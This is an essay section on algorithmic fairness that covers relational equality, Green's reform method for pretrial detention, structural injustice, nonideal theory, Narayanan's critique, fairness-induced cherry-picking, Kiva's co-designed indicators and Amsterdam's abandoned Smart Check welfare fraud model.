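Training on examples may not solve the problem either. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's judgements about the pirates, but the models mostly learned to give the most common human answer. The researchers suspect they had too little data to teach the models anything deeper.

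Most of this evidence comes from short questions with fixed options. Tang and colleagues also analysed eight million conversations between copies of the same model, and found that giving a copy a demographic identity generally made it less likely to change its answer, an effect that multiple-choice scores would not reveal. This test is more realistic, but it still measures formal fairness, because it assumes that identity should make no difference where it is irrelevant. An employer that tells a model to take disadvantage into account would need a different test. The employer could give the model the same applications with and without the instruction, vary the wording and the order, and check whether the applicants who move up are the ones the instruction was meant to help.

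## Changing the institution around the model

An employer can tell a language model to take disadvantage into account, but the instruction affects only who gets the job. It doesn't improve the schools that some applicants attended or help the people who aren't hired. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists therefore think that anyone who wants substantive fairness should work mainly on the institutions around a model.

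### Standing as equals

This view draws on *relational equality*, the idea that people should relate to each other as equals, which Anderson developed as an alternative to luck egalitarianism. Distributive theories count two people as equal if they have the same amount of something, such as income or welfare. Anderson instead counts them as equal when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and neither has to grovel to be heard.

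Anderson begins by observing that egalitarian movements have historically opposed social orders that rank people by worth. Those at the top of such an order may use violence against those below them, keep them out of public life and make them work for nothing. Ending this often takes more than a larger share of goods because, as she puts it, "Private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression." For example, gay people have campaigned to appear in public without fear and disabled people have campaigned for public spaces they can use, and money would not meet either demand.

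Goods still matter, because a destitute person lives at the mercy of others. Anderson would guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part as equals in work, politics and public life. Every citizen should have the same number of votes, but not all capabilities need to be equal. People can stand as equals even if only a few have doctorates or some are bad at cards. The guarantee lasts a lifetime, so a bad choice early in life does not end it.

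A bank cannot tell from its approval rates whether it treats its customers as equals. Two groups might receive loans equally often while members of one group face humiliating interviews and terms they cannot contest.

### Three dilemmas

Green combines this theory with the work of Fishkin and another legal scholar, Martha Minow. Anderson, Minow and Fishkin each describe a choice in which both options look bad.

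For Anderson, it is the luck egalitarian's choice between blaming disadvantaged people and pitying them.

Minow's book *Making All the Difference* describes a "dilemma of difference", in which identical treatment can hold some children back and special treatment can stigmatise them. In the 1960s, San Francisco's public schools taught everyone in English, and pupils who mainly spoke Chinese fell far behind. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that this denied them a meaningful chance to take part. The decision encouraged programmes that took such pupils out of ordinary classes for part of the day. In the same decade, parents of disabled children were campaigning against separate classes. Minow adds that "different" is always a comparison. A Chinese-speaking pupil seems different because the school was set up for English speakers, and a school can change its arrangements.

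Fishkin's dilemma concerns contests for scarce places. Picking the best performers fails for the same reason as in the warrior society, but attempts to correct for past advantages never fully succeed and cause bitter disputes. In Brookings' *Bottlenecks*, he imagines a completely fair test at eighteen that permanently settles who gets the most desirable jobs. Opportunities would be equal, yet people who failed would have no second chance. His follow-up, Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, suggests asking why so much depends on one test.

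He calls such a test a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A society can help people through a bottleneck or around it. If most jobs require English, for instance, the society can offer more English lessons and reorganise some workplaces so that fewer jobs require English.

A screening algorithm can be a bottleneck too. Fishkin says in an interview that a bottleneck is too tight when former prisoners cannot get any job at all (*'Bottlenecks' Exposes Obstacles*, Texas Law, 2014). One employer that rejects people with criminal records may not have this effect, but a whole industry using the same screen might. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes that no set of algorithms should severely limit anyone's access to opportunity. An employer could not check this by testing its own model, because access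 also depends on what other employers do.

Green thinks the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity resembles these dilemmas, likening predictive parity to a uniform standard and equalized odds to special treatment. The comparison is loose, since equalized odds does not in itself favour anyone. But he does not need it for his main point, which is that a choice between two bad options may look unavoidable only because everyone has taken the surrounding institutions as fixed.

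### Green's three steps

Green turns this into a method for anyone worried about inequality in a decision:

1. Find out whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. Look for reforms. *Relational* reforms reduce the disparity before anyone makes the decision. *Structural* reforms change the decision so that it does less harm to the people it goes against.
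3. Consider whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

He thinks the usual statistical measures are appropriate if both answers in the first step are no, but not enough if they are yes.

In college admissions, a relational reform might spread school funding more evenly between Black and white pupils, or broaden what counts as academic achievement. A structural reform might create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Either would lower the stakes in the debate over affirmative action. Green borrows three tests from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright to narrow a long list of possible reforms: whether a reform is desirable, would work, and could win enough support.

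He rejects putting substantive equality into a mathematical model, which he says would "narrow and distort the concept". A formula ranks only the options its designer has listed, and the list may leave out a better one. If a program can only recommend releasing or detaining a defendant, it can't recommend offering the defendant a lift to the courthouse, whatever fairness measure it uses.

Nobody can test whether a court has followed the method correctly, and two conscientious officials might reach opposite conclusions. Green accepts these drawbacks. He describes the method as a compass, and thinks no set of instructions could settle such political questions in advance.

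### The pretrial case

His main example is the decision to detain people before trial. He answers yes to both questions in the first step because he attributes the racial difference in risk to discrimination and thinks detention adds to the disadvantage.

The earlier example of a risk tool that never errs, which flagged half of Group A and a fifth of Group B, can show how the two kinds of reform work together. If the court jails each flagged person for 60 days, members of Group A spend 30 days in jail on average and members of Group B spend 12. The gap is

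(0.5 − 0.2) × 60 = 18 days

| Reform | Flagged in Group A | Flagged in Group B | Days in jail if flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 60 | 18 days |
| Relational | 40% | 20% | 60 | 12 days |
| Structural | 50% | 20% | 20 | 6 days |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 20 | 4 days |

The tool is perfectly accurate in every row, so the whole improvement comes from changes outside it.

For relational reform, Green cites research suggesting that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime. He would also repeal laws that criminalised certain behaviour in order to subjugate minorities. His structural reforms include detaining fewer people, responding to risk with social and material support, and limiting the damage detention does to people's cases and careers.

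The evidence for that damage is fairly strong. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, relied on the fact that courts assign bail judges to cases almost at random. Some judges detain more people than others, so whether a defendant is detained can depend on which judge hears the case. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and there was some evidence that it reduced formal employment. According to the Council on Criminal Justice (2023), a later review of 57 American studies found that detained people had worse results on every outcome except charge reduction, where there was no significant difference.

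Releasing more high-risk defendants may affect public safety differently in the short and long term. In their study of bail judges, Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial but had no overall effect on future crime. Green's explanation is that detention prevents some crime now and causes more later. He argues, partly because there was no overall effect, that courts can stop detaining many high-risk defendants without compromising safety. But releasing more people could mean more victims this year and fewer in later years, a trade-off that is difficult for a judge to defend. The study also provides little evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain, because it depends on cases where judges differ. Those defendants are probably the ones a risk tool would rank highest.

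Green also reports that reoffending did not rise in several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that some support programmes have reduced it. Newer research gives him some backing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* finds growing evidence that pretrial reforms are not increasing crime. The organisation's overview of the same research, *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*, adds that detention contributes to new arrests. Both summarise 20 studies that the organisation selected, so they cannot show what the evidence as a whole supports.

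The case for any particular alternative is less certain. *Meta-Analytic Review of Pretrial Research* found very little rigorous pretrial research. Some conditions of release seemed to affect whether defendants came to court, but none of those it examined was related to whether police arrested them again. Help with housing or addiction is different from a condition of release, so these findings do not refute the case for support. But a court should test a programme before relying on it to prevent crime.

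Green brings in algorithms only at this point. They could help people get welfare or housing, or speed up the clearing of old criminal records. Statisticians have already used police data to show how stop-and-frisk searches affected minorities. A risk model could also direct support to the people it flags. For example, a model that predicts missed hearings could help decide who gets a phone call as well as a text message. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* describes research on court date reminders. Green would also widen the definition of risk to include the harm that detention does to defendants and their communities. He recommends experiments on how people use a tool's advice before any court adopts it.

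### Accurate scores with compensation

In *Biased algorithms* (The Conversation, 21 January 2019), the philosopher Tom Douglas also looks for fairness outside the model, but gives accuracy a much larger role. He imagines a mother and father who each favour a different child. Both parents act unfairly, yet the children may end up equally loved. Likewise, a policy can have fair results even if one part of it, such as a risk score, fails a fairness test.

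Douglas proposes that designers simply make algorithms as accurate as possible, and that regulators, with expert and democratic input, block or offset any unfair effects. A state could block them by offering people with high risk scores rehabilitation instead of more time in prison, or offset them by offering Black people priority in programmes that lower their risk. He compares this to medicine, where doctors do their best for their own patients while funders and policymakers try to share resources fairly.

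Green could accept much of what Douglas proposes. Replacing prison with rehabilitation is a structural reform, and lowering a disadvantaged group's risk is a relational one. The two writers disagree about the value of an accurate score before those reforms exist. Douglas thinks equalising error rates would probably increase the total number of people wrongly predicted to reoffend or not to reoffend. Green's objection to the perfect tool would apply here, because an accurate score can make detention look like the natural response to risk.

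The effect of an accurate tool therefore depends on whether the court changes its practice first. If the court has already replaced jail with support, there is good reason to want accurate scores, because mistakes would send help to the wrong people. If the tool comes first and the regulator never acts, the designers will have made an unjust practice more efficient. The comparison with medicine assumes a working regulator, which many courts do not have. Giving priority by race would also face serious legal obstacles in the United States, although a programme could select people by poverty or neighbourhood instead.

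Another weakness of the division of labour is that designers told to make a model "as accurate as possible" must still decide what it should predict. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost well but still passed over sicker Black patients. Designers therefore have to consider fairness at least when they choose the target.

### Injustice without a single culprit

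Regulators can only offset an unfair effect if they can trace it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to explain why tracing it may be hard. For Young, *structural injustice* exists when social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving other people more opportunities. It usually results from many people and organisations pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. Hertweck and colleagues used the term for a system whose failures fall mostly on one group, whereas Young is concerned with the processes that produce such patterns.

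Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have pushed up the cost of housing. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm, which the company, under public pressure, has made satisfy a measure of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But she still cannot afford the rent, and she will probably sink into debt.

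Kasirzadeh argues that the fairness of the loan matters little while the company continues to make the city unaffordable, and that the announcement is a form of "ethics washing". The example is persuasive about the announcement but less so about fair lending in general, because it assumes that the loan will do Mandy no lasting good. Someone who needed a loan to train for a better job would have good reason to care how the bank chose its borrowers. Kasirzadeh in fact regards the two kinds of justice as complementary.

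Someone still has to act even if nobody in particular is to blame. Young proposes a *forward-looking* responsibility, which concerns what people should do next. It falls on everyone who takes part in the process, and its extent depends on their power to change the process, their privileges, their interest in changing it and their ability to act together. The company has the power to change its plans for expansion. Its engineers are privileged and could press it to do so. Mandy has the strongest interest in change but little power, so her part may be to join her neighbours in pressuring the company and the city council.

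Researchers have only begun to measure such processes. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) notes that work on relational equality in machine learning has rarely modelled particular sources of inequality beyond distribution. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, models some processes in which people or places are connected. This doctoral thesis uses "structural" more broadly and technically than Young does, to cover any setting where relationships affect results, such as a network or a ranking.

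One study in the thesis concerns navigation apps. If an app sends everyone along the shortest route, the businesses on that route get all the passing customers. The proposed method also sends some travellers along slightly longer routes that keep bringing them closer to their destination, choosing routes that help the businesses with the least exposure. Another study examines how systems that suggest new contacts on social networks can make popular people more central and leave minorities more isolated, with each round of suggestions building on the last. A third shows that a ranking based on comparisons between pairs can place people too low simply because few evaluators could compare them with anyone.

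Ferrara also addresses how to tell a real disparity from chance, a problem that affects Green's first step. Suppose an employer accepts half of all applicants regardless of group. It will still accept seven or fewer from a group of 20 about 13 percent of the time, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The thesis replaces such fixed limits with statistical tests that account for group size and show when a group is too small for any conclusion.

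These methods can show that a disparity exists and sometimes how a network makes it worse, but they cannot establish that one group dominates another. They mostly measure visibility, which is one more good to distribute. Gaining visibility may not free a group from domination, just as a shop that gets more passing customers may still be subject to its landlord's power.

### Deciding before the reforms arrive

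Green says that his method allows an escape from the impossibility of fairness. This is true of a relational reform that makes the groups' base rates equal. A structural reform leaves the base rates as they are, so an imperfect tool still cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but the trade-off matters less because the tool's mistakes do less harm.

Reforms also create trade-offs. A city that spends more on housing has less for schools, and a support programme with 50 places for 200 eligible defendants needs a rule for choosing who gets in. The dispute about error rates could start again, this time over who misses out on help. Green acknowledges that his method does not end moral conflict and that equality has to be weighed against other values, such as liberty and loyalty.

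Courts and software companies do not control housing or schools, but Young asks people to use whatever power they have. A judge can order fewer detentions, and a developer can refuse to build a tool or tell the court that reminders might work better. Refusing may achieve little if a less careful company takes the contract, so the ability to act together matters. Green adds that his reforms do not depend on one another, so a court can stop detaining people for minor offences without waiting for better housing.

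But some reforms will take decades, and a judge may have to decide tomorrow whether to release a man accused of a violent crime. The judge needs a standard that treats him like others in his position. Green describes his method as an expansion of ordinary fairness testing, yet he recommends the ordinary tests only where there is no hierarchy. That leaves too little guidance for decisions that must be made before reforms take effect. If a tool systematically overstates the risk posed by Black defendants, courts will jail more of them even while reforms are under way, so they have good reason to check for such errors now. Green's warning still applies if a court treats passing the check as a reason to stop looking for alternatives to jail.

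The method also depends on recognising a hierarchy. A reader who replied to Douglas on an Oxford University site objected that nobody knows what fair outcomes look like, since people's tastes lead them to different careers. The objection is reasonable for jobs but weak for jail, because hardly anyone chooses to go there. Even with jail, people who agree on the figures may disagree about whether they reflect oppression. Green would give disadvantaged communities a significant voice in deciding this, because he thinks they are generally better than privileged groups at recognising hierarchies. He suggests starting with the groups between which disparities are most obvious, then examining how race combines with class, sex and other divisions. But deciding which communities count as disadvantaged already requires some idea of what a hierarchy is.

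Anderson's later work offers a more definite starting point. She distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem, as emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) explains. Roughly, these concern who gives orders to whom, whose interests count, and who receives honour or contempt. For a risk tool, researchers could look for evidence in interviews and court records on whether defendants can challenge their scores, whether the definition of risk includes harm to defendants, and whether officials treat a high score as a mark of bad character. People would still have to judge how much inequality of each kind amounts to a hierarchy.

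## Who chooses the principle, and whether it can be specified in advance

Green would give disadvantaged communities a voice in deciding which differences reflect a hierarchy. Most other proposals leave their central choices to whoever builds the system. For example, someone must choose the groups before a hospital can begin minimax training, and must decide what counts as talent before RAWLSNET can calculate anything. Critics of every approach ask whether people can make such choices before they see the results, and who has the right to make them.

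### Measuring the distance from an ideal

*Ideal theory* is the method of describing a just society and judging the actual one by how far it falls short. Rawls worked out his principles for a society where nearly everyone follows them, and left the response to injustice to *nonideal theory*, which he thought should come afterwards. Fazelpour and Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most work on fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair set of decisions, write a formula for how far a model's decisions depart from it, and adjust the model to shrink the gap.

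Decisions can be unjust even without a gap between groups. A judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but wrongs every prisoner who deserved release. The size of a gap also doesn't indicate its cause. In American universities, Asian students, despite past discrimination against them, are over-represented relative to white students, while the gap between white and Black students results from discrimination. A formula that treats all groups alike counts both gaps as the same kind of unfairness.

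Closing a gap can also hurt the people it should help. Lipton and two colleagues studied admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, using a method that had to equalise admission rates for men and women without looking at gender. The method relied on clues such as the applicant's subfield. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the programme admits 60 people:

| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
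|---|---|---|---|
| Women in human–computer interaction | 60 | 12 | 18 |
| Men in human–computer interaction | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Women in machine learning | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Men in machine learning | 80 | 32 | 24 |

The admission rate for women rises from 25 to 30 percent and the rate for men falls from 33 to 30 percent, so the programme achieves demographic parity. But machine learning, the subfield with the fewest women, admits a quarter fewer women than before, and human–computer interaction admits four more men. Future applicants would also have a reason to avoid machine learning.

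Finally, we cannot tell from a gap between groups who should act on it. If an employer hires few people from one group because of poor schools, the duty to act might fall on the employer, the schools or the government.

These objections apply to some substantive proposals more than others. RAWLSNET is very exposed to them because it calculates the probabilities of an imaginary fair society. Liu and colleagues' work on credit scores is less exposed because it models what a lending policy will do to borrowers. Formal fairness is vulnerable too. Someone who argues that colleges should ignore race now because a just society would ignore it is also trying to copy an ideal without considering the effects of doing so.

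Fazelpour and Lipton see the impossibility result as further evidence for their view. A decision-maker controls only the predictions, and in an unjust world, no set of predictions can close every gap at once. Someone who starts from an ideal therefore still needs a reason to close one gap rather than another.

Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, replies that ideal and nonideal methods answer different questions. Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, for instance, tries to establish what fairness requires of a prediction, and its simplicity helps, much as a frictionless surface helps in physics. It was never meant to tell a court what to do. For people who do have to act, Sahlgren describes six nonideal approaches:

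- Remove clear injustices without defining perfect fairness.
- Rank the available models against one another and against the current process.
- Treat fairness as a long-term goal and plan the steps towards it.
- Find out how past injustice shaped the data, and correct for it.
- Study what people do with the predictions.
- Plan for the fact that others will not do their part.

The last approach raises the question of what a fair lender owes when other lenders discriminate, which would not arise in an ideal society. The lender might owe only its own share of fairness, or it might have to make up for the others. Some would say that the others' failure cancels its duty.

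Sahlgren thinks developers need both kinds of theory, because a series of practical compromises may lead away from justice, and nobody would notice without some idea of what justice requires. This is a good defence of fairness measures as a subject of research, but it doesn't answer the practical objection. A gap is a reason to investigate, and a developer who closes it without investigating may do harm.

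### Finding out what one values

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and says the experience disillusioned him. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistics have little bearing on whether people are treated justly, and that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and its appeals process.

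He also doubts that organisations can tell a computer what they value. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom challenged the usual view that policymakers agree on their aims and then look for the best means. Lindblom observed that they compare particular policies and choose one, often without agreeing on why it is best. He thought they had no alternative, because how much people value one thing over another depends on how much of each they would gain or lose.

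For example, an official who runs a benefits office may value both speed and accuracy. She may not be able to say how many days of delay she would accept to avoid one mistake, but if someone shows her a plan that pays everyone a week earlier and makes 50 more mistakes a year, she can probably say whether she wants it.

The principle normally has to be chosen before a learning system is trained, because training requires an objective to optimise. Narayanan worries that the most persistent people will then get their goals into the system, or that engineers without any authority will choose whatever is technically convenient. His example is the allocation of donated organs. Doctors and the public may care about how many years of life a transplant adds, but also about what each patient deserves. He argues that the move to algorithms has put considerations like added years of life ahead of the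 others, a major change in medical ethics that happened without much public debate.

Narayanan's example of same-day delivery concerns how much fairness to require. In 2016, Amazon used cost and efficiency data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Journalists found that the chance of living in one of these neighbourhoods was over twice as high for white residents as for Black residents. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates the effects of segregation, but he does not know how large a gap would be acceptable, or how much of the country's history Amazon should have to correct. One could devise a fairness measure to support almost any answer. He thinks the public should settle the question through politics.

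In hiring, a fairness measure can distract from the more basic question of whether a tool works. Companies that sell screening software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether it predicts who will do the job well. When journalists tested one tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face raised the score considerably. A tool that scores people almost at random could pass a bias audit. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people. An audit of a single tool cannot detect this, because it compares only the people that tool scores.

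Lindblom's argument suggests that people need to see concrete options before they can state a principle precisely enough for a computer. Narayanan accordingly recommends settling goals while building and testing models. A developer could train several models and show officials who gains and who loses under each, as Gupta and colleagues do when they plot trade-offs before choosing a fairness rule. Narayanan also praises a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson. Few people could put a number on the value of liberty if asked directly, but the survey asked them to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

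Even carefully chosen rules will fail to cover some cases that nobody foresaw. A former Facebook moderator recalled a photo of a Black child in a white family, with a caption about every home needing a pet. She could not get the post removed because the rules did not cover a picture and caption that were dehumanising only in combination. An organisation that states its principle in advance therefore also needs someone with the power to depart from it.

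### When the best model picks weaker candidates

People may also discover that a formula permits something they never intended. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, prove that optimising a fairness measure can force a model to choose weaker candidates over stronger ones *from the same group*, which they call *cherry-picking*. Using a separate cut-off for each group avoids this because it keeps the ranking within each group.

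Their proof uses the mathematics of cake-cutting, which studies how to divide a cake among people who like different parts of it. For a college, the applicants are the cake, and they are divided between two imaginary players. One player gets the admitted applicants and values them by how many will graduate. The other gets the rejected applicants and values them by how many would have dropped out. A division is efficient if neither player can gain without the other losing. The college can produce an efficient division by ranking applicants by their chance of graduating and admitting everyone above a cutoff. If it instead admitted someone less likely to graduate than an applicant it rejected, swapping the two would benefit both players.

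Each group of applicants is a cake of its own, and a fairness measure restricts how the college may cut them. Under demographic parity or equal true positive rates, at least one of the best solutions simply moves the cut-off for each group. Predictive parity can require an inefficient cut. Suppose 75 percent of the men whom the college admits go on to graduate, and the college must match this figure for women without changing which men it admits. There are 100 women:

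| Chance of graduating | Women |
|---|---|
| 90% | 40 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 0% | 20 |

At first the college admits only the top 40 women, of whom 36, or 90 percent, graduate. This holds women to a stricter standard than men. If it also admits the middle 40, 60 of the 80 women graduate, or 75 percent. But it could reach the same figure by admitting the top 40 and 8 women who are certain to drop out, since 36 out of 48 is also 75 percent.

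If the college has room for only eight more women, it cannot meet the requirement by taking them in order of merit. It must either admit no women or pass over stronger women for weaker ones. The eight who are certain to fail gain nothing from their places, and their failure may reinforce prejudice against women. Wilms and Heitz pointed to a similar problem in lending, where a bank satisfies predictive parity by refusing its safest applicants.

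The theorem covers a wide class of measures that, like predictive parity, always improve when a model gets better at its task. It shows that for some groups and some ways of scoring performance, every optimal model cherry-picks, but it does not establish how often this happens. Favier and Calders expect it to be fairly common, because the proof relies on a minority for whom predictions are less accurate, and data about marginalised groups are often poor. They advise developers to aim for accurate probabilities first and then apply any fairness policy as a separate, visible step. This prevents the worst surprises, but someone still has to choose the policy.

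### Experts, voters and the people affected

In practice, experts have made most of these choices, with some results. Narayanan lists a few cases in which organisations responded to findings of bias. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped its recruitment tool, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer areas. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

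Expertise can also lend authority to weak claims. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform pymetrics, which called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. Proving that two measures conflict also gives an expert no special right to decide which one a court should use.

Narayanan thinks contested choices should be made through democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. He criticises researchers for treating fairness as a way to redistribute opportunities without having to persuade anyone. He says redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, and he expects fierce resistance there once people notice.

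Democratic decisions have more legitimacy, but they may be unjust and may not last. American politics has produced both the Civil Rights Act and the 2025 order against enforcing disparate-impact rules. A group that faces discrimination has good reason not to want its protection to depend on its popularity, which is why many countries prevent ordinary majorities from changing some rights. Voters are also unlikely to debate the threshold of every model that a city uses.

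*Co-design* brings in people who know a system first-hand. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, and so affects which borrowers get funded. Nine employees from five departments took part in three two-hour workshops.

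Kiva employees raised many concerns that a comparison of funding rates would not show. A clear photo of a smiling face may attract lenders, which is unfair to a borrower who cannot take a good picture. Lenders need some context to understand a loan, but too much information overwhelms them. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how far Kiva should be "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair, instead of giving them good search tools and letting them choose.

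Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many visitors become lenders, and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. But the employees could not combine their indicators into an overall judgement of fairness, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee proposed setting weights, watching the results and then adjusting the weights, which is close to Lindblom's account of how officials work. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to put the indicators on a dashboard to help staff discuss trade-offs.

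No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers say they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that recruiting borrowers across many countries and languages would be difficult. The absence of both groups probably affected the results. Turning visitors into lenders may well help borrowers in the long run, as several employees argued, but almost any online platform would want to measure something similar. Lundgard's process for choosing capabilities starts with the people affected, but at Kiva the employees had to speak for them.

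### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to combine all three kinds of authority. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm used by the national government had helped cause a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

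The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history of Smart Check, the city's welfare fraud algorithm, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses its results. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

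The city then had to choose a fairness measure. These are the results of its first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, as an investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. It considered the last row too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The choice was thoughtful and based on how the decision affects people, but the measure was still bias-preserving, so it placed no limit on how much the rate of justified investigations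 could differ between the two groups.

Deloitte's consultants, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-person committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the Participation Council still asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Elected members of the city council learned of the project in March 2023, a few months before the pilot, and one said they were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

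By then the city had corrected its first model by reweighting the training data according to nationality. The correction worked in tests but not in the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
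| Reweighted model in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

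The model did not achieve its practical aims either. It led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because over half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction, though some of the change may be due to chance because there were so few applications.

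In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Some staff wanted another year to improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Smart Check was a serious test of whether a city can equalise errors in practice, but hardly one of substantive fairness, because the city asked only how to choose people to investigate. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust that recipients feel. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods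 alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. The recipients could influence which features the model used, but not whether the city built it, which was the decision they cared about most.

### The principles already in use

Defenders of such projects can point out that the alternative to Smart Check was biased. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city had made no systematic attempt to correct this bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, says that going back to the caseworkers was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

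Existing institutions also apply principles, even if nobody has written them down. A caseworker who sends one application to the investigators and lets another through has weighed the risk of fraud against the harm of a needless inquiry. A model makes that weighing explicit, so others can challenge it. The Participation Council could object to the use of age as a feature because it could see the list of features. In Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists say that, to their surprise, the city immediately gave them everything they had asked for. They could then test the model for bias against parents, which would have been very difficult to do with caseworkers' judgements.

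This is a strong argument for stating principles openly but a weaker one for automation. Amsterdam could have measured its caseworkers' bias without building a model to replace them. Openness also depends on the institution, not the technology. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. And seeing a principle is of limited use to people who cannot reject it. Van der Vliet says that recipients had always known the old process was discriminatory. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
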